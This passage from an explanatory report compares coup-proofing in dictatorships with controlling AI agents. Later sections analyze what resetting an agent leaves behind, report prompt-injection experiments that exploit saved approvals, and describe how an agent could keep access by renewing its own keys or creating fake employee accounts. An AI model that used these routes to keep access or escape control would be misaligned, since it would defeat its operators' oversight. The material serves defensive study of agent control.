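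Jin combined sixteen measures, including presidential guards, civilian ministers, purges and cuts in military spending, to avoid relying on a single one, and used a statistical model to estimate each measure's weight from the data. In 76 countries between 1965 and 2005, higher scores on this index were associated with fewer coup attempts. The index covers much more than counterbalancing, so this result may not contradict De Bruin's, though it appears to. Military regimes have the lowest average scores, partly because officers often hold their cabinet posts. In Powell's data, these regimes were about twice as likely as civilian ones to face a coup attempt. Jin's extra controls were for democracy and income rather than military rule, so the result may partly reflect who was running the government.

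The studies also define "success" differently. Powell's dissertation measures whether an attempted coup succeeds. Jin measures whether a country has a successful coup in a given year, so a year with no attempt counts as a year without a successful coup. On Jin's measure, anything that prevents attempts will also appear to reduce success, even if it doesn't help the ruler once a coup begins.

Gassebner and colleagues took the most skeptical approach. Researchers can often get the result they expect by choosing which other factors to control for, so the team collected 66 possible causes of coups from earlier studies and ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of them. They counted a factor as robust if over 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects fell on the same side of zero. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and political instability met this standard,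 but counterbalancing and other features of the military did not.

This agrees with De Bruin, because the study measured only whether coups happened, not whether they succeeded. Gutmann made the same point in a review of De Bruin's book, and wanted to see how the results on coup success would change under different measures of counterbalancing. Gassebner and colleagues also stress that their test is very strict, and that failing it isn't evidence that a factor has no effect.

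Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer over the period, and people often credit coup-proofing. Albrecht argues that coup-proofing gave rulers more time in office and ended the cycles in which one coup quickly followed another. But the risk of falling to a coup stayed constant during these longer spells in office. Even a low yearly risk adds up over a long reign, so a ruler with a 3% risk each year would have a 60% chance of falling to a coup within 30 years.

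Albrecht also found that plotters tend to strike either just after power has changed hands or when a ruler has ruled long enough to become a lame duck. The first pattern fits poorly with Sudduth's argument that rulers are fairly safe just after taking power in a coup. Powell's estimate that a country with a coup attempt one year has a 38% chance of another the next also fits poorly with Sudduth's argument. But it isn't a direct test, because it includes failed attempts, which leave the old ruler in power.

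There is reasonably good evidence that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, though not all studies agree. The evidence that it prevents coup attempts is weak and depends heavily on how researchers measure counterbalancing.

### Political officers

Some dictators place loyalists inside the army to watch it, instead of building a rival force outside it. These political officers, called commissars in communist armies, serve in ordinary units and report signs of disloyalty to the regime, often through the ruling party. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied these officers in dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and found that they were very good at preventing coup attempts but not at defeating coups already under way.

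Political officers are spread thinly across many units and report upward, so they are well placed to hear about a plot. But if they miss it, each one is alone among armed soldiers who may be taking part, with no force to call on. A presidential guard can fight as a unit, but it spends little time in the army's barracks, so it is less likely to notice a plot.

Mozambique had a failed coup attempt in 1975, the year of its independence, and introduced political officers in 1978. It then went more than 40 years without another attempt, despite a long civil war. This is suggestive, but the country also had a strong ruling party, which may have prevented coups in other ways. Detecting plots and deterring them both benefit the ruler, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the general effect, because officers who know that someone is watching may never start plotting.

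A ruler with both political officers and a guard would have some protection at each stage. For someone dividing work among AI agents, the equivalent question is whether the agents would report or resist one another.

### Sudan and Russia in 2023

A counterweight is an armed force with its own commander, so it can stage the coup it was meant to prevent, as Niger's presidential guard did in July 2023. Earlier that year, much larger counterweight forces had turned on the army in Sudan and on the military leadership in Russia.

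Sudan's government created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013, drawing on militias from Darfur. *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan's Meteoric Descent* describes how the group was meant to fight rebels cheaply but outgrew this role and became a private army. The RSF also gave the country's dictator, Omar al-Bashir, a powerful force outside the army's command. Its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, fought for the regime for years. In 2019, as Bolte recounts, Hemedti joined army general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan in the coup that removed Bashir.

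De Bruin's account implies that the Rapid Support Forces would resist that coup, because the new rulers would be tempted to disband them. But this reasoning applies best to a force that can't protect itself once its patron is gone. The Rapid Support Forces were too strong to disband easily, and Hemedti got a share of power in the new government. Terrorism Monitor's *Can the SAF Defeat the RSF in Sudan?* adds that they financed themselves and had backers in Libya, the United Arab Emirates and Russia. A presidential guard that depends on the president for money has much more to lose from a coup.

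A planned political settlement later threatened the Rapid Support Forces' independence. The army was to absorb them, but Burhan and Hemedti couldn't agree on how or when. Creamer Media's *Sudan created a paramilitary force to destroy government threats* (2023) reports that Hemedti also accused Burhan of trying to push him out of politics. War broke out on April 15, 2023, with each side blaming the other, and more than 400 people died in the first 11 days. *The Fall of Khartoum* (Etefa, 2026) describes how the Rapid Support Forces quickly overran the city.

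Hemedti's fighters resisted the army, as a counterweight is supposed to, but they were defending their own organization, and there was no longer a ruler to protect. Their force had money, weapons and foreign backers, which amount to independent power in the sense used for AI agents, and the attempt to bring it under control helped start the war.

Russia's Wagner group, a private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought alongside the army in Ukraine and quarreled bitterly with the army's leaders. It is a looser example of counterbalancing because it fought mainly at the front and abroad, and its job was not to guard Moscow. It would not count as a counterweight under De Bruin's 60-mile rule. But it was a large armed force outside the army's control, and its revolt tested the forces that did protect the capital.

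The trigger was again a plan to end Wagner's independence. The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* traces the mutiny to an order that would have disbanded Russia's private military companies by July 1, 2023. After failing to get an exemption, Prigozhin sent fighters toward Moscow on June 24. Only a minority of Wagner's roughly 20,000 fighters took part. According to International Crisis Group (2023), security forces had reportedly set up defenses in Moscow, but Prigozhin made a deal before reaching them. Belarus's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, brokered the deal, and the fighters who had revolted received an amnesty.

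Analysts disagree about whether this was a coup attempt. CEPA calls it a mutiny by someone who wanted better terms and never meant to topple the regime. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* describes it as a mixture of mutiny, coup and rebellion that researchers can still study as a coup attempt, because it challenged a system of power centered on the president. If CEPA is right, the outcome is weak evidence of how well Moscow's defenses would have deterred a real attempt to take power. Even if it was a coup attempt, we don't know how hard the security forces would have resisted, because the two sides never fought for the city.

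Wagner's revolt fits Sudduth's warning about trying to weaken people who are already strong. The order set a date after which Wagner would no longer be an independent force, and Prigozhin revolted a week before it.

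## The cost of coup-proofing in war

Coup-proofing usually makes an army fight worse. The leaders in Bausch's experiment gave up a little military strength when they rotated their generals, and in real wars the loss of strength can be much larger. The clearest case is Iraq, whose army fought badly against Iran for years and then improved quickly after Saddam Hussein lifted some restrictions on part of it. But rulers tend to use several measures at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one weakens an army.

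### How each measure weakens an army

A commander needs much the same things to win a battle as to carry out a coup. Soldiers have to trust the commander enough to take risks when ordered, and the commander has to know which units are steady and which junior officers can act alone. Both take months of training and fighting together, and frequent rotation leaves little time for that. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) describes how Saddam kept moving officers between commands, and how one officer suggested to him during the war with Iran that he stop.

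Dividing an army makes it hard for its parts to fight together. In a modern attack, the artillery has to shift its fire just before the infantry arrives, and tanks need infantry nearby to protect them from ambush. Units learn this coordination by practicing together. In Iraq, the Republican Guard answered only to Saddam, and the Popular Army, a militia run by the ruling Ba'th party, had a chain of command outside the defense ministry. Officers were afraid even to speak to one another, in case someone accused them of plotting. Some senior officers later said they often got news of the front from the media before they got it from their own commanders.

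*Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell, 2014) points out that a rival force also takes people and money from the regular army. By 1980, the Popular Army had 250,000 members and the regular army had 200,000. Popular Army members usually had about two months of training, mostly with small arms.

Coup-proofing can reduce a general's chance of winning a war, which McMahon and Slantchev model as θm / (θm + n), where θ is the army's competence, m is its resources and n is the enemy's resources. An army with a competence of 1 and resources of 2 has an even chance against an enemy with resources of 2. If the ruler moves half of the army's resources to a guard that stays in the capital, the army's chance falls to one in three.

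Promotion for loyalty puts less competent people in command. Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. In 1980, a division commander told Saddam that a capable officer had missed a promotion only because he didn't belong to the party. Saddam allowed the promotion, but only after a long discussion of whether the officer was trustworthy.

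Incompetence can help make an officer loyal. Scharpf and Gläßel studied Argentina under military rule and found that the least capable officers joined the secret police. Mattingly (2022) explains in *How the Party Commands the Gun* that these officers' poor career prospects elsewhere tied them to the regime.

Saddam also restricted training, made most battlefield decisions in Baghdad and punished failure severely. Commanders therefore hid their losses and went without reinforcements that honest reports might have brought. These policies helped protect Saddam from a coup, but their costs didn't come from rotating officers or dividing the army.

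### Evidence from many wars

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested whether coup-proofed armies fight worse, using pairs of attackers and defenders in military engagements between 1965 and 1999. As Sudduth reports, they found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each defender killed.

Their measure of coup-proofing was the "effective number" of ground forces that a country had, which is

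1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one organization's share of the country's ground troops. A country with a single army scores 1. If it has an army with 80% of the troops and a guard with 20%, it scores about 1.5, and if the two are equal it scores 2. The measure takes no account of how often commanders moved or why they got their jobs, so the result is evidence about the cost of division, and says little about rotation or loyalty.

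Narang and Talmadge found in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that regimes that used coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after controlling for regime type and material strength.

Casualties and victories are both imperfect measures of how well an army fights. Talmadge notes that an army can have low casualties because it is skilled or because it surrendered at once, and that Germany fought very well in two world wars that it lost. Rulers' choices about which wars to fight may also bias the results. Powell found that counterbalancing weakened the link between a ruler's fear of a coup and the tendency to start conflicts abroad. If rulers with badly divided armies avoid wars, the ones who do fight may be unusual.

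A more basic worry is that rulers may be more likely to coup-proof armies that are already weak. A poor country with quarreling officers is likely to have both a bad army and a nervous ruler, and the army might fight just as badly without coup-proofing. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found only a weak correlation between military strength and counterbalancing, which is some evidence against this explanation. But an army that is strong on paper may still fight badly. A better test would compare units of the same army under different rules.

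### Iraq's war with Iran

Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* makes this kind of comparison using two pairs of states at war: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. The states in each pair were fairly evenly matched in the factors usually thought to decide how well an army fights. All four governments interfered constantly in their armies, and Talmadge argues that the kind of interference mattered more than the amount.

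North Vietnam's leaders kept close control of their army but generally promoted officers on merit, trained their troops hard and let commanders in the field make decisions. South Vietnam's leaders generally did the opposite on promotion, training and command. They treated their 1st Division much better, and it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. National wealth and culture can't explain why that division fought better than the rest of the same army.

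Iraq also allows a comparison over time. Saddam distrusted his army, which he reportedly compared to "a pet tiger". From 1982 to 1986, the war with Iran was largely a bloody stalemate. In 1986 and 1987, his generals persuaded him to change how he ran the Republican Guard. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen by its end. The table shows the main changes Talmadge describes.

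| Policy | Most of the war | Republican Guard from 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Frequent moves between commands | Ended |
| Division | Guard, army and Popular Army under separate command | Still separate, but with a working general staff inside the Guard |
| Promotion | Mainly loyalty and family ties | Much more weight on performance in battle |
| Training | Short and restricted | Large exercises on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
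| Decisions | Mostly made in Baghdad | Field commanders had much more say |

The Guard then won a series of quick battles that ended the war in 1988. Saddam immediately removed many of the officers who had led the Guard to victory. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge links the Iraqi army's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to Saddam's return to his earlier practices.

This is strong evidence that coup-proofing had been holding the army back. Iraq had the same ruler and much the same society throughout, and Saddam never gave up personal control. But the Guard also got new equipment and took outstanding officers from the rest of the army, so part of its improvement may have come from weakening other units. Iraq also used chemical weapons. And Kenneth Pollack, one of the historians Talmadge relies on, emphasizes that the Guard's exercises and the attacks that followed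 were heavily scripted, so they may have required less initiative than the results suggest.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending rotation, because Saddam changed so much else at the same time. We can learn slightly more about division. The Guard fought well even though it stayed outside the army's command, but Saddam removed some of the divisions between Guard units that had to attack together. This suggests that how much division weakens an army depends on whether the separated units need to work closely together.

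### The fall of Mosul

Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, recalls that observers were shocked in 2014 when Islamic State easily took territory in Iraq and Syria. Its biggest gain was Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Probably no more than a few thousand fighters captured it on June 10, after a much larger garrison collapsed.

Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister since 2006, had tried hard to prevent a coup. He gave orders to commanders through a personal office, bypassing the defense ministry. He also appointed many senior officers on an acting basis, which avoided a vote in parliament and left them dependent on him. These measures probably contributed to the collapse. Officers who owed their posts to Maliki had little reason to report that their units were in poor shape, and it was often unclear who was in charge. When senior commanders left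 the city the night before it fell, the remaining troops soon fled.

Several other causes had little to do with coups. Corrupt officers collected the pay of soldiers who had deserted or never existed, and later in 2014 the next government said it had found 50,000 such names on the army's payroll. This corruption did overlap with coup-proofing, because a prime minister who values loyalty will tolerate corrupt officers who are loyal. Many of Mosul's mostly Sunni residents saw the army as a hostile Shia force and gave it little help. American troops, who had provided much of the army's support, had left in 2011, and the war in Syria had given Islamic State a base across the border.

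Mosul might still have fallen without Maliki's coup-proofing, though perhaps not so quickly. The Counter Terrorism Service, an elite force that also answered to Maliki outside the defense ministry, held together much better than the regular divisions. It had selected its recruits carefully and trained for years with American special forces. Like the Republican Guard in 1988, it shows that a force outside the normal chain of command can fight well if it has good soldiers and enough training.

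### Can rulers avoid the trade-off?

If McMahon and Slantchev are right that a grave and obvious threat keeps officers loyal, rulers have less need to weaken their armies during a major war. Talmadge and Piplani found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (2016) that the risk of a coup does fall during long wars between states.

Yet rulers don't always loosen their controls when the danger is obvious. Iran's leaders kept their restrictions throughout the war with Iraq, even for the Revolutionary Guards, whom they trusted more than the regular army. Saddam suffered terrible defeats in 1982 but waited four years to make major changes. He may have waited because his officers hid bad news from him, leaving him with the kind of poor information that McMahon and Slantchev blame for the dilemma. If so, Saddam's own methods of control had kept him from seeing that he could safely loosen them.

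Another possibility is that picking loyal officers lets a ruler drop the more damaging measures. McMahon (2015) argues in *Protecting the State* that officers who are unwilling to rebel don't need limits on their ability to do so, so a ruler can trust an army of loyalists with more power. The main case is again Iraq. The Guard's top officers in 1986 were still overwhelmingly Sunnis from around Tikrit, Saddam's home town, even though he was choosing them more for their skill. Saddam apparently had some doubts about their loyalty, because he set up a Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad while the original Guard was at the front.

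McMahon and Talmadge agree on much of what happened in Iraq, but Talmadge attributes the Guard's improvement to Saddam's decision to reward competence, while McMahon emphasizes that Saddam could let competent officers use their skills because they came from a group he trusted. Both could be right, in which case selecting for loyalty does little harm when a ruler has enough trusted people to choose from, and a lot when the ruler must choose between loyalty and competence.

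Reiter (2020) argues that some rulers avoid the trade-off by using methods of control that don't lower the quality of their officers. North Vietnam's army, which was under close political control and fought well, seems to be an example. Mattingly's data on more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese military partly support Reiter. China's leaders usually promoted officers with some mix of political ties and professional experience, but the balance shifted with the threat:

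- Around the unrest of the late 1980s and a leadership crisis in 2012, the share of generals on the party's Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21% to 39%.
- When tension with the United States grew in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%.

These numbers show what leaders believed they needed and don't measure how well the army would have fought. But if leaders could easily have had both loyalty and experience, they would have had less reason to change the mix.

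Some rulers accept a weak army and make up for it with allies or unconventional weapons. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2015) found, using worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, that states with coup-proofed armies were more likely to form alliances and to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam's use of chemical weapons against Iran fits this pattern. A ruler may therefore avoid defeat even when coup-proofing has greatly weakened the army, so the record of wins and losses could understate the damage.

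Competence can also make an army less willing to defend a ruler against a mass uprising, which is the form of disloyalty Paine considers in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. In Mattingly's summary of the reasoning, strong, competent soldiers may expect to keep their positions under the next government, so they have less reason to fight for the current one. A ruler who mainly fears an uprising might therefore prefer a mediocre army that would fall with the regime, even if no general is plotting a coup.

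### The removal of China's senior commanders

China's recent purge of its military leaders has affected the whole high command. A US government report listed 43 senior officers China removed between July 2023 and December 2025. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. This left Xi Jinping and the general in charge of discipline as the only members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. These removals were dismissals rather than reshuffles, in the sense those terms are used for cabinet ministers.

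Yang (2025), in *Five Key Factors Behind Irregular Leadership Changes in the People's Liberation Army*, expects the purge to make the armed forces less ready for war. Commanders from different services will avoid working closely together, because investigators might accuse them of forming a faction. Junior officers who see their superiors fall will take fewer risks and avoid responsibility. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, adds that Zhang and Liu were among the few senior officers with combat experience, and that training replacements will probably take several years.

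Wuthnow (2026) argues in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* that most of the removals are meant to improve readiness. Xi wants the armed forces to reach a set of goals by 2027, including the ability to win a war over Taiwan, and corruption is hindering this. The first officers removed were mostly from the missile force and the department that buys weapons. From mid-2024 the investigations spread, and 16 of the next 25 officers removed were operational commanders. In 2025, the military told its inspectors to look for exercises that didn't resemble real combat.

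Wuthnow thinks a factional struggle is less likely to explain the whole purge. Eighteen of the 43 officers had worked with or near He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission who was also purged, but most had no career link to him or to Miao Hua, the other supposed leader of the faction. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the officers' careers and the Chinese government has published very little about the charges.

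Yang and Wuthnow disagree more about Xi's motives than about the effects. Wuthnow also thinks the purge has probably set back readiness, because many posts are empty or filled by less experienced people. The long-run effect depends on what the dismissed commanders were like. If they were faking exercises and buying faulty missiles, the armed forces lost less by dismissing them than their records suggest. China has kept holding demanding exercises, including one around Taiwan in 2025, but without a war it is hard to know how much damage the purge has done.

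Xi might also be willing to accept much worse performance in war in exchange for protection from coups. Sudduth notes that Saddam stayed in power for more than a decade after his disastrous defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because he had already removed anyone who could have punished him for it. Coup-proofing an army mostly benefits the ruler, while the soldiers and the country suffer most of the harm.

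### Costs by measure

Rotation weakens an army because commanders know their troops less well and the troops trust them less. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from rulers who also used other measures, so we don't know how much harm rotation itself does. Dividing the armed forces makes it harder for units to fight together and takes resources from the main army. The statistical evidence for these harms is stronger than for rotation, and the Republican Guard's success suggests that they are greatest when the separated units share a task. Selecting for loyalty lowers competence, at least when the ruler has few trusted people to choose from.

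A company can rotate or fragment its AI agents without using less capable ones, so it doesn't directly face the loss of skill that armies suffer when officers are chosen for loyalty. But rotating and dividing agents may well make them less effective, as it does with military units.

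## What resetting an AI agent erases and leaves behind

Resetting a long-running AI agent often removes less of its power than it appears to, because most of what the agent could use against the company is outside the text that the reset deletes. For example, a key to a cloud account still works after the agent has lost every record of creating it.

Resetting can mean ending the running instance, wiping the memory that later instances would read, or revoking the agent's credentials. A company can do any of these without the others, and each leaves different things behind.

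### What each kind of reset removes

Zhu and Cai warn that an agent's context, memory, resumable task records, learned skills and lasting authority are "not interchangeable". Ding and colleagues sort what outlives an instance into three layers. The first is what the agent carries forward, such as facts, skills, unfinished tasks and scheduled triggers. The second is a "governance envelope" around the first, made up of permissions, credentials and records of where each item came from. The third is effects in the outside world, such as payments and messages, which the agent caused but doesn't own.

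The table applies these distinctions to the company whose agent has managed its cloud accounts for six months. "Wiping memory" here means deleting the notes and other saved text that later instances would read.

| What the agent holds | Ending the instance | Wiping its memory | Revoking its credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Removes it, unless the harness saved it | No effect on a running instance | No effect |
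| Memory files | No effect | Removes them, though copies and summaries may survive | No effect |
| Learned skills | No effect | Removes them only if the wipe includes the skill files | Skills remain, but some stop working |
| Scheduled jobs | No effect | Usually no effect | Jobs still start, but fail if they need a revoked credential |
| Credentials | No effect | Makes them harder to find | Removes those the company knows about |
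| Money and computing accounts | No effect | No effect | Cuts off accounts the company controls, but not others |
| Commitments to outsiders | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| State shared with other agents | No effect | Removes only this agent's own copy | Can stop new messages, but leaves old ones |

Context is the easiest to erase, but the company should end any running instance before wiping the notes file. A running instance has already read the notes and may write them back.

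Memory files are harder to erase completely. Ding and colleagues describe systems in which a deletion removes content from the main store but leaves it in summaries and search indexes. Other systems never delete anything and only lower the priority of old items, which then come up less often but can still be retrieved with the right query.

Wiping an agent's memory removes some power. A stored preference can gradually turn into a permission. In Ding and colleagues' example, a user likes fast checkout, and after many purchases the agent may treat this preference as a reason to skip asking for confirmation. Deleting the preference removes that power because nobody issued a credential for it.

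Skills are saved procedures for doing a task. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four agents that run on a user's own computer and can install extensions. Skills for these agents are mostly written instructions but can also include programs. A company might wipe an agent's notes but keep its skills, because the skills took months to develop. If one skill explains how to copy files using the forgotten key from the third week, the next instance will learn about the key from it.

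A scheduled job can run even if the agent doesn't remember it. If the Sunday-night job starts a new instance, that instance gets its instructions from the schedule, even with a blank memory. If the job is an ordinary script, it runs without any AI. Revoking credentials stops the job only if the job depends on one of them, and a script that deletes files on the machine where it runs may not need any.

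None of the three resets affects money that has left the company's accounts, or a server that the agent rented from another provider and paid for in advance. Commitments can also outlast a reset. Suppose the agent has emailed the cloud provider's sales staff, promising that the company will spend $2 million a month for a year in return for a discount. After the wipe, the provider still has the email and perhaps a good legal case. Ding and colleagues note that such effects often can't be undone and that the best available response may be to compensate for them, for example by paying a cancellation fee. People can also remain attached to an agent after a reset.

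Wiping an agent's notes does little if other agents have already copied them into their own. In July 2026, for instance, messages on a board that OpenAI agents shared remained after the agents that wrote them were reset. Ding and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues, in which biased judgments in shared records spread to later agents. Liu and colleagues found no safe level of contamination.

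Some operators restore an agent to an earlier saved state instead of a blank one, which can cause new problems. If the agent pays an invoice at noon and the company then restores it to its 11 a.m. state, the agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays again. The provider may not recognize the second payment as a duplicate, because the model words the two requests slightly differently. Zheng and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, point out that a restored agent can also regain permission it had already used, so that it can use an approval for one payment to make two.

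### Why a complete reset is safe in a narrow sense

If an agent starts every task afresh, people can judge its safety one task at a time. They need only check that its instructions are clean and that it has permission for each action. Once it carries state forward, an action can be wrong because of something that happened months ago. Ding and colleagues propose five conditions that such an agent should meet:

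- A stored record may influence an action only while somebody's current permission covers it.
- Information or access for one user or task must not silently spread to others.
- Deleting a record must also delete the copies and summaries that came from it.
- A summary must keep enough detail for people to trace and correct its contents.
- Every action must link back to the records behind it, so that people know what to repair if a record turns out to be bad.

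An agent that erases everything between tasks automatically meets all five conditions, because it has no old records to misuse. Ding and colleagues call such an agent safe in a narrow sense, but useless for work that depends on experience.

The argument works only if the reset is complete. An agent that loses its context every night but keeps a working key can break the first condition the next morning. The last condition also offers limited reassurance. If the agent made a harmful payment yesterday, wiping its records doesn't return the money, and it makes it harder for the company to find out why the agent made the payment.

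Researchers have worked much more on helping agents accumulate state than on removing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it and only 66 with forgetting it. Just 27 offer any form of rollback, which means undoing decisions that rested on a bad record, and none of them reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action, comes up in 72 works.

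These numbers describe a selected set of papers, and another team might have chosen or coded them differently. But the selection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because most of the searches were for work on topics such as deletion, authority and rollback. The field is also changing. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

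Some of this neglect may be sensible. If an agent stores the wrong restaurant preference, the user can correct it without a system for reversing its effects. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable state, but argue that many agents now keep credentials and unfinished tasks, where mistakes have serious consequences. Their figure of 27 also combines very different things, since restoring a stored fact is much easier than reversing a payment. Methods for reversing outside effects, which include most of what would count as independent power, are rarer still.

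### Permissions that outlive the situation

Many agents ask the user before doing something risky, such as running a command that could delete files. They save the answer to avoid asking again. The saved approval can then apply in a situation the user never considered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this "residual authority" in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026).

For example, a programmer lets an agent run a project's tests, and the agent saves a rule allowing that command. A week later, the agent opens a stranger's project, where the same command starts a program that steals passwords. The rule still allows the command, so the agent runs it without asking.

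Zhang and colleagues examined eight coding agents in real use. Four of them, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode, turn an approval into a rule that later tasks can reuse. The team ran ordinary programming tasks through the agents' permission systems and measured what share of the later actions that would have needed approval at the start no longer did. In Goose, an approval covers every use of the same tool, and the share was 100% after one task. Gemini CLI matches only the basic command, and its share was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode match commands more closely, and reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

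Zhang and colleagues next tested whether attackers could exploit these permissions. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. For each case, they listed the actions that the attack required, found harmless tasks that would lead a user to approve those actions, and ran those tasks first. They then compared the attack with and without the saved approvals, using six AI models.

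They broke down the chance of a successful attack as

P(attempt) × P(no approval needed, given an attempt) × P(success, given no approval needed)

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 64 earlier tasks, the attack success rate was 0.476 × 0.995 × 0.741, or about 35%. Without saved approvals, the middle factor was zero, so no attack succeeded. The rate rose from zero to 28% for GPT-4.1, 24% for Qwen3-14B and 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action.

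As approvals accumulated, the software around the models let more of their harmful attempts through. The models themselves did not generally become more willing to do harm, and Gemini attempted the harmful action in 48% of cases, down from 90%. The saved approvals aren't part of the text that the model reads, so erasing the agent's context would leave them in force.

The zero at the start probably exaggerates the benefit of having no saved approvals, because the experiment treats a request for approval as the end of the attack, while a real user might click "allow". The evidence also concerns outsiders hijacking an agent, not an agent with its own aims. It is still relevant to independent power because a saved approval works the same way whoever is behind the action.

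Zhang and colleagues also ran 55 attack cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using each tool's real approval system. The approved command stayed the same, but something it relied on changed, such as the program it launched. Saved approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Goose was the most vulnerable and Codex the least, which fits how broadly each tool applies an approval.

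### Credentials that expire

The obvious remedy is to issue credentials that expire soon, cover only what the task needs, and go to one instance for one task. At the company, the instance that checks the bills would get a key that works for an hour and can only read invoices and pay registered suppliers.

Keys that expire stop working even if the company's staff forget to delete them. Suppose the agent's instances create three keys a week, and staff forget to delete one in ten. If keys never expire, about eight forgotten keys will still work after six months. If each key expires after a day, usually none will.

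Narrow permissions also help a lot, as Zhang and colleagues found when they changed the rules for reusing approvals. The table gives the attack success rates for the four vulnerable models after 64 earlier tasks.

| What a saved approval covers | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11–35% |
| The tool within a limited set of resources | 2–12% |
| The tool on exactly the same resource | 1–4% |
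| Only what rules for the current task allow (Progent) | 0–1% |
| Only the task for which the user gave it (PAuth) | 0% |

Even an approval for one exact resource left some risk, because a later task could use that resource for a different purpose. Tying approvals to a task eliminated the extra attacks, but the user must then approve the same action again in every new task. Zhang and colleagues would prefer a system that keeps an approval while the circumstances stay the same and asks again when something important changes. They do not settle how a system would decide which changes are important.

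*Back to the Future*, a post from the US government's standards institute, NIST, warns that people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking. This is less of a problem if the company issues keys automatically whenever it assigns a task, because the person who assigned the task has already decided it should happen.

Official advice on AI agents increasingly favors this approach. The NIST post recommends short-lived, tightly scoped credentials and a separate identity for each agent, so that agents don't borrow a person's password. It also recommends tying each token to its proper holder, so that a thief can't use it. NIST says much of the technology already exists, including the OAuth 2.0 standard that many websites use to share access without sharing passwords.

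In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) lists excessive privileges as one of five main kinds of risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarized the advice as strict control of privileges, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight, and told organizations to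 introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Letting an agent run a company's entire cloud infrastructure for six months would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

### Wiping memory without removing access

If the company wipes the agent's memory, the line about the forgotten key disappears from the notes file. The next instance won't know about the key at first, so the wipe helps somewhat.

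The wipe may not help for long. NIST says that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and that agents may find abandoned credentials while trying to complete a task. The new instance has the same weights as the old one and works on the same accounts. If it needs to copy files and lacks permission, it could well search the same folders and find the key. The company has also deleted the one record from which its staff could have learned where to look.

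A reset would work better if the operator read the agent's notes and revoked every key they mention before wiping them. This would still miss keys that nobody wrote down. Setting keys to expire disables those too, so expiry matters more than a thorough wipe.

But expiry fails if the agent can renew its own access. If a key lasts an hour, a scheduled job could request a new one every 50 minutes for six months. The agent would in practice have permanent access, although at any moment the company would see only a key with less than an hour left.

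Renewal can be less blatant. Many systems give software a long-lasting credential that it exchanges for a series of short-lived ones, so its access can last as long as the long-lasting credential does. An agent with permission to create accounts can also get around expiry. The agent in the example gives new employees access, so it could create an account for an employee who doesn't exist, and that account would remain after the agent's own key expired.

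The power to renew therefore has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. A separate system could issue keys only for tasks that a person has opened, and stop when the person closes them. Pirch and colleagues describe one step in this direction. NemoClaw, an agent they studied, runs inside a restricted environment with no direct access to stored credentials. This doesn't solve the problem of the invented employee, which would require the company to check new accounts against payroll records that the agent can't edit.

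A company can test whether expiry works by stopping all renewals, waiting until the longest time limit has passed, and checking which keys and jobs still function. Anything that still works is access that a reset would have left behind.

### What METR found inside AI companies

AI companies use agents internally, often with access to valuable computers and code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether such agents could escape their operators' control. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to information about how the companies used them.

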